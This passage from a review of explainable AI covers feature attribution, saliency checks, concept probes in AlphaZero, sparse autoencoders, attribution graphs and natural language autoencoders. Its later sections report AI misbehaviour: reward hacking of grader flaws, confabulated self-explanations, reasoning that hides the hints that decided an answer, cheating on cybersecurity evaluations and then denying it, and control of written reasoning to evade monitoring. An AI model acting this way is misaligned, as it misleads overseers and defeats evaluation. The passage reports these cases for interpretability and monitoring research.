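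In a separate survey, 86 percent of responses showed that people either settled disagreements between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree. This would make the explanations more consistent, but they could still all be wrong.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which have values of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is always the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. A user therefore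 has to choose the method that fits the question.

The same method can also give a different explanation after a company retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets, mostly using models that combine many trees. They prove that if equally good models can rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete at once. Averaging over at least 25 models makes reversals rare, but it ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. The average is useful to a researcher studying the data, but it does not explain the individual model that refused a customer.

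### Maps that survive randomization

A saliency map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

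The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing gradients, produced practically the same map throughout. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible even though the signs of the attributions had become unrelated to the original ones, so a viewer could easily miss the change.

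A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the task. On images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. The original result still shows that a plausible map is no evidence of faithfulness, but not that guided backpropagation is always useless. The test is still used as a minimum requirement for new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

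### When attributions are no better than guessing

People often read a positive attribution for income as a sign that a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, which means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
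- The input can vary around its actual value, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighborhood that the question is about.
- The class of models is flexible enough to combine any of the behaviors in question near the case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks usually are.
- The person relies only on the attribution.

Suppose the person wants to know whether the score rises or falls as income increases near the applicant's own level. Whatever rule she uses, her worst-case chance of recognizing a model whose score rises and her worst-case chance of recognizing one whose score falls add up to at most 1, a total she could also reach by tossing a coin.

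If a model's only input is income, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the output minus the average output. If an applicant's score is 0.7 and the average is 0.5, the attribution is 0.2. This could be true whether the score rises or falls around her income, because different scores at distant incomes could keep the average at 0.5.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, but no method did well on images. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change but can mislead about larger ones.

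The best reply is to test the exact question by running the network. For example, an engineer may want to know whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5 percent changes the output by more than 1 percent. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. This requires a known limit on how fast the output can change.

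Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a broader negative result. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the result. If people know only that a model is a smooth function, neither its gradient nor a counterfactual is informative, because the model could do almost anything a short distance from the input. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A developer can make these explanations informative by guaranteeing that the output changes slowly with the input or that the explanation also holds for nearby cases.

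Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act. But their definition is demanding because it concerns knowledge of the model as a whole. An applicant can still learn from a counterfactual exactly how the model would treat one altered application, which may be all she wants to know.

### Language models

These methods remain in use for language models, where the inputs are words or parts of words. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes programs that change part of a text and check how the output changes, and others that search for edits that reverse a prediction. Deleting words can leave a sentence that nobody would write, so a program called Polyjuice generates realistic variants instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compared a new method with LIME and a gradient-based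 version of Shapley values, though on only seven prompts.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that fits all these methods. An attribution is faithful, for a stated set of alterations and margin of error, if it predicts how those alterations change the output and if the model was trained on inputs altered in this way. Gradients fail the first requirement when the alterations are large, and methods that blank out words usually fail the second. The paper proposes including altered inputs in training, so that the model has already seen text with masked words. This changes the system to make it easier to explain, as Horacek recommended for decision trees.

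Attributions for language models also seem better at finding what is present than what is absent. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP and similar methods to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, while it judged whether film reviews were positive. They used pairs of texts that differed in a known way. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.79 at locating an inserted signal and 0.52 at locating a deleted one. This matters when explaining why an application was refused, because the reason is often something missing from it.

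### Inputs without concepts

Rerunning a network with specified changes to its input can show that the changed parts mattered under those changes. For example, "With these patches gray, the label changes from wolf to husky" is a faithful explanation, and anyone with access to the network can check it.

Changing the input can show which parts of it affected the result, but not which concept the network used. In the wolf experiment, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or just a light background at the bottom. LIME highlighted those patches, and the students supplied the word "snow". An engineer could test which of the two mattered with photographs of white sand or of snow in deep shade, but would first have to think of both possibilities. Similarly, changing an applicant's postal code may show that it affected her score, but not whether the network uses it as a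 sign of income, ethnic origin or something people have no word for.

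## Neural networks: finding human concepts inside

Checking whether a credit network treats a postal code as a sign of ethnic origin requires looking at its activations. In 2017 Horacek thought concepts were unlikely to be found there, except in networks with a special structure, such as gated networks, where a program can display what happens at intermediate levels. Researchers have since found many human concepts in ordinary networks. Showing that a network uses a concept is harder than finding it, and explaining a whole result this way is harder still.

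### Testing for a known concept

Researchers test for a concept with a probe, a small model that they train to recognize the concept from a network's activations:

1. They collect inputs for which they know the answer, such as chess positions in which the king is or is not in check.
2. They run the network on each input and record the activation at one layer.
3. They train the probe to predict the answer from those numbers, without changing the network.
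4. They test the probe on new inputs.

Most probes are just weighted sums. If z is the activation and c is the value of the concept, training looks for weights w and a constant b that minimize

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ...)

w·z means multiplying each number in z by its weight and adding up the results. The first part of the formula is the probe's error. The second part keeps most of the weights at zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the concept itself from almost any record of the board. To check for this, researchers also train probes on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network. If those probes do just as well, the network's training has contributed nothing.

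McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied this method to AlphaZero, a successor of the Go program in Horacek's opening example. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers tested it for 116 concepts that they had programmed themselves, and for parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a chess program with much human chess knowledge built in. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions.

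Probes could predict many of these concepts with high but not perfect accuracy. For most, accuracy was low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly, with nearly all the improvement in the first ten of the network's 20 main layers. This is strong evidence against Horacek's "virtually nothing". AlphaZero had no human labels to learn these concepts from, unlike a network trained on pictures that people have labeled, which might pick up human concepts from the labels.

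A network's version of a concept can differ from the human one, even when a probe finds it. One probe used AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 of the probe's extreme errors that favored White, Black's queen could be taken during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead slightly in such positions, while Stockfish does this outside its scoring function. The probe for Stockfish's "threats" score became more accurate as AlphaZero improved, then less accurate.

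### Present but not used

A successful probe shows only a correlation. In the credit network, a probe might predict ethnic origin quite well just because the network processes the postal code and the two are correlated. The later layers of the network need not depend on the combination of numbers that the probe uses.

An explanation of AlphaZero that cited "imbalance", Stockfish's score for the mix of pieces each side has left, would probably be unfaithful, even though strong players understand the concept. McGrath and colleagues could detect imbalance with probes in AlphaZero's early layers, but not in the last layer before the network splits into one part that proposes moves and another that evaluates the position. They also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation from six Stockfish scores, and imbalance got a weight close to zero.

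A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the concept in a way that a weighted sum cannot detect. And probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. When McGrath and colleagues used a program to break AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without naming any in advance, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

### Concepts that nobody named in advance

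In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those later layers for concepts that human players might not have. They represented a concept as a direction, a list of weights v with one weight for each number in the activation z. The weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The method compares the continuation it chose with a worse one that it rejected, and looks for the simplest direction that separates them:

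minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + ... such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every move

Here z⁺ is the activation at a given move of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ is the activation at the same move of the rejected one. For a concept that the chosen continuation avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. As written, a list of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a working program must also require a minimum gap.

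Suppose the activation has only three numbers, with z⁺ = (2, 5, 1) and z⁻ = (2, 1, 3), and the required gap is 1. The first number is the same in both, so its weight is zero. A weight of 0.25 on the second number gives a gap of 0.25 × 4 = 1. The third number could also produce the gap, but it would need a weight of −0.5, which is larger in size. The answer is v = (0, 0.25, 0). Problems of this kind are called convex. Any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, so a program can find it reliably.

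Most directions found in this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice:

- Teachability. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that illustrate a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
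- Novelty. They recorded AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on games between grandmasters, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The second filter tests whether a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which is not quite the same as whether a player would find it new.

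### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The final test was on people. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each received three or four concepts, with four chess puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
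|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

The four players together went from 25 percent correct to about 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because the spread of results across the concepts implies at least 0.3. With the larger error, the average gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but four players is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

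The players may also have learned, more generally, to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level already do this. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question, as one did for the early version of AlphaZero.

One puzzle illustrates what a concept looks like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade, and have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

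This explains the move well, but the researchers had to write it themselves because the method supplies only example positions. They describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit many chess moves, and they concede that it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. They also looked for statistical links with concepts that already have names, and found one with "space", the area of the board that a player controls.

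Horacek's vocabulary criterion requires concepts that the listener knows or can learn. The grandmasters apparently learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, at least well enough to use them, but nobody could state them in a sentence that answers "why this move?" A refused phone customer would have little use for example applications without a statement of what they share.

### Sparse autoencoders

Language models contain far more concepts than chess does, and researchers cannot list them all in advance. They also cannot find the concepts by examining one neuron (one of the network's simple units) at a time, because most neurons help represent several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

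A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It learns a large collection of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from just a few. If h is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how active that feature is, a typical version minimizes

‖h − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ...)‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + ...)

where no aᵢ may be negative. The first part is the error in rebuilding the activation, and the second is a penalty for using many features. Suppose there are two neurons and three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (3, 3) is three times the first feature plus three times the second, which costs 6 in the penalty. It is also about 4.2 times the third feature, which costs only 4.2, so the autoencoder uses the third feature alone.

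This formula doesn't require a feature to mean anything to a person. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active and writing down what those texts have in common. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a critique of a newer method that describes activations in English, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that the usual check on these names is weak. It measures how well a name predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. A name for something that merely tends to occur alongside the real cause can pass this check and then fail on different data. Similarly, "snow" might seem to explain a network that reacts to any light background, until the network is tested on light backgrounds without snow.

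### Attribution graphs

Features alone do not show how a network reaches a result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect them. A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and processing layers, which work on the information at each word. The researchers train a substitute for the processing layers that is made of features. It works much like a sparse autoencoder, except that it reproduces a layer's output instead of its own input.

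For a particular text, the program then draws an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output:

1. It runs the model and holds the attention layers fixed as they were in that run. The contributions then simply add up.
2. It gives each arrow a strength, which is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second.
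3. Where the substitute differs from the original, it adds the difference as an "error node", so that the output matches exactly. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
4. It removes whatever contributed little. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20 percent of the behavior that the graph explains.

The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so a researcher groups related features by hand and draws a simpler diagram.

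### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps or memorized a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers changed the features inside the original model and watched what happened:

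| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened, but "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completed the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

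"Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is therefore a real explanation of the model's answer. It is short and uses familiar concepts, and there is good evidence that it describes the model's computation. But it is incomplete, because the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths in almost every case they examined.

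Graphs can also show reasons that are not in the input. When the model had to write a second line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Horacek noted in 2017 that systems lacked explanations of their own strategy, and this work begins to provide them. But the researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

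Another version of the model had been trained to exploit known flaws in automated graders. It also exploited some that this training had not covered, such as a supposed bias toward extra verses. Asked for a one-line poem, it often added a rhyme about the task. The graph traced this rhyme to features for the graders' flaws, a cause that users could hardly have guessed from the poem alone. Suppressing those features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 percent.

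### Why changing a feature is a better test than naming it

The name "Texas" summarizes the texts in which a feature was active. One Texas feature, for example, responded to texts about the state's law and government. The swap tests a more specific claim, that the model uses this feature to choose the capital. If the feature had merely accompanied the answer, replacing it would have left "Austin" unchanged. Šekrst and Geld point out that the explanation is separate from the test, so a wrong explanation can fail it.

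With the method Lindsey and colleagues used, features in the layers before a certain point always respond as the graph predicts, so their responses don't show that the graph is correct. The researchers consider changes in the model's output the best evidence.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect on a model's answers. The experiment tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A sparse autoencoder found features that responded strongly to one particular name. Suppressing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But when Munigety suppressed fifteen of them at once, the model still completed 98 percent of the sentences correctly.

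The features that responded most selectively to a name tended to have less effect on the answer (correlation −0.56). When the wording was unfamiliar, they often stayed active but had much less effect. Choosing features by how closely they match a concept would therefore tend to produce the wrong ones for an explanation. Much larger models may behave differently.

A small effect can also be misleading, because removing one thing may change little if something else can produce the same result, as with the coma and the raised calcium in the Bayesian network. This makes it easier to show that a feature matters than that it does not.

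### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features and estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, including the Dallas case. Even in those cases, the findings covered only a small fraction of what the model did. In Munigety's experiment, the full autoencoder accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the activations, but the fifteen features with a clear meaning for the task accounted for only 31 percent.

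The method also doesn't explain attention. Because it holds the attention layers fixed, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there, and for some questions that is the most important step.

The graphs also take a lot of work to understand. In its account of the method, Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a text of only tens of words. Someone may be willing to spend that time to explain one important failure, but a phone company that refuses thousands of applications cannot spend it on each one. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the software available for models whose weights are public. For any other model, only the company that holds the weights can draw the graph, so a customer or a court would need its cooperation.

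The most basic objection is that the substitute may not work the way the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues built a substitute with 10 million features for a small research model. In a test that left out the easiest cases, it predicted the same next word or part of a word as the original only 50 percent of the time without the corrections from error nodes. With the corrections the outputs match, but the two may still compute them differently. Šekrst and Geld compare the substitute to the animals that biologists study in place of people. Conclusions about the substitute apply to the original only as far as the two are alike. Jacovi and Goldberg's point about imitations therefore also applies to the inside of a model.

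Changing features in the original model reduces this problem, because a bad substitute would tend to predict effects that do not appear. Some of the problem remains, since the features being changed still come from the substitute. Šekrst and Geld still regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard. Their main worry is that it takes too much labor to apply widely, and that methods designed to save labor may also eliminate the independent test.

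## Neural networks: explanations in the model's own words

The easiest way to explain a language model's answer is to ask the model. It can explain any of its answers in fluent English, at whatever length the user wants, and respond to follow-up questions. Such an explanation easily meets Horacek's criteria of focus, vocabulary and granularity. It can still be unfaithful, because nothing ensures that it comes from the computation that produced the answer.

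### How Claude adds

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the answer about the capital of Texas, also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph showed two computations running side by side:

- One estimated the size of the sum and put it near 92.
- The other used only the last digits. It worked like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

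The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two together gave the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

This explanation is short and describes a familiar, correct way to add, but it is a confabulation, a fluent but false statement about a system's reasoning or input, because the model did not add that way. Someone who believed it would expect the model to add 20-digit numbers in the same way, since carrying works at any length. The model's method of combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is off by less than 5, which is much harder to achieve with long numbers.

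Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contained many descriptions of carrying, so it learned how people explain addition. It also had to develop a way to add within its own activations, and nothing in training connected that method to the explanations. The result resembles REX, the expert system with a separate line of explanation, but the model's separation arose in training rather than by design.

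### Can a model observe its own states?

A model's explanations would be more trustworthy if it could detect what happens in its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for calling this introspection. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. The model must also represent something about those states, such as "my answer was a guess", and not merely use them. They argue that current evidence does not establish that models introspect in this sense.

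In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then showed the model some examples and asked it to sort new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well. When the groups were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always picking the larger group.

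In a 2025 experiment that is harder to dismiss, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the direction for a concept to the activations of Claude models, and the models could sometimes detect the interference. Singh and colleagues repeated this with four openly available models and added a comparison in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward the concept. The models often reported interference in these cases too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. They seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify what it was. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

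The most encouraging result for explanation comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who in 2025 trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, although the weights could not be inferred from the question. They may have stored the weights as facts about themselves without observing their own decision process, which would not be introspection in the strict sense. But a loan applicant who wants to know how much her income counted needs only a correct answer. The addition case shows that models do not always have such knowledge.

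### Planting a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This differs from an explanation given afterwards because the model can use this reasoning when it answers. If Claude had written out the carrying first, those steps might have produced the sum.

The reasoning steps a model writes out might also have made no difference to its answer. In one type of test, researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert errors into it. Šekrst and Geld point out that the answer often stays the same, which means it did not depend on the changed steps.

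Another test plants a hint and checks whether the written reasoning mentions it:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favors another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. They count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

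In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the chosen option but no sign that the hint had decided it. The test can reveal this omission but cannot show that an explanation is accurate, because a text that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else.

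Newer tests also look at whether models break rules without any planted hint. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, 475 times each, and all five cheated in some runs, for example by looking up answers online. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models identified their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some had written hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitoring program may have missed some cases.

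One reason to trust written reasoning was that models had little control over it. An OpenAI-led study asked 13 models to solve problems while changing how they wrote their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that they succeeded in 0.1 to about 15.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

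These figures measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it leaves out its reasons without being asked. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in separate OpenAI tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. Still, readers can no longer assume that a model is unable to keep something out of the text.

Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the hardest of these would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and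 colleagues (2026) write in the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

When a model solves a problem this way, there is no written reasoning to check, so any explanation has to come afterwards, as it did for 36 plus 59.

### Translating activations into English

Another approach, developed at Anthropic, is the natural language autoencoder, which produces a short English text from an activation and then rebuilds the activation from that text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). This differs from a sparse autoencoder, whose features someone has to name afterwards.

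It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it in a few short passages.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. It has just the layers up to the one that the activation came from.

Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because an unmodified copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

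In the second stage, the two copies train together. If h is the activation, z the description and r(z) the reconstructor's output, they minimize

average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

After each attempt, the training program adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error. It also makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error, while a penalty keeps its style close to that of the warm start.

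The researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − r(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so even the finished versions missed a fifth to two-fifths of the variation between activations.

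These formulas don't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. The finished versions don't seem to rely on a hidden code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions have anything to do with the model's behavior. They returned to the couplet about grabbing a carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They then tried to change the plan:

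1. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese".
2. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and calculated the difference between the two activations.
3. They added this difference to the model's own activation at the line break and let it continue.

The edit worked about half the time. One successful line ended in "a ferocious mouse", but others were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

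The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention them. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt.

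Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations influence the output, but not that the descriptions have identified what the activations represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an activation as the model's belief about the reward, but it could equally represent the instructions or a tendency toward a certain answer. The same edit would change the output in the same way in each case.

### False details

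The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in descriptions of neighboring words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to single statements. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

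Readers can check a claim about the passage against the text, but they cannot check in this way a claim that the model was planning a rhyme or suspected a test. The accuracy figures do not cover claims of this second kind.

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" This is useful when someone knows what to ask, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 percent in either direction. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A natural language autoencoder receives no question, so if its description mentions a test, the idea did not come from a question.

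### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld mainly object that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, which it can do without describing what the activation does. They imagine a description listing apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and stating its purpose, to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. In that case, deleting the purpose would not change the score, even though the purpose is the only part that explains anything. Replacing the purpose with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

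Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the truth of claims affects how well the reconstructor works. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually increased the error more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the topic also increased the error more than removing an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewards being close to the right subject. The differences were noisy, and all the claims were about the input text.

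Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection on 40 conversations. For each one, he compared the verbalizer's description with up to eight alternatives. Some alternatives described other conversations, and others were the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". He ran each text through the reconstructor and counted how often the original description's reconstruction was closer to the actual activation than the alternative's.

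| Alternative | Original came closer | Error added by the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 320 of 320 | 23.86° |
| One claim made false | 60.2% | 0.06° |
| One word swapped mechanically | About 50% | 0.05° |

The error is the angle between the reconstructed and actual activations. The result for false claims comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with guessing (50 percent). Lightly rewording a description without changing its meaning added 1.78° to the error on average. Rewording a true description therefore affected the reconstructor more than making it false while keeping nearly the same words.

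This is good support for the objection, but the test has several limits:

- It covers one autoencoder, for a small model with about 7 billion weights.
- The judge was the reconstructor, not a person. This should have made the task easier, since the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and the comparison used the actual activation, which a human reader never sees.
- Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, although verbalizers are known to confabulate.
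- Every false claim was about the conversation, so someone could have caught it by reading the conversation. Claims about the model's plans or intentions might be easier or harder to tell apart.

The test shows that a high reconstruction score is no reason to believe any particular claim the verbalizer makes, but it does not measure how many of those claims are false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness claim by claim, checking whether each is true of the activation and grounded in it.

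### Checking descriptions by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to suggest explanations, which they then check with other methods rather than asking readers to rely on the reconstruction score. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

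In another case, an early version of the same model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

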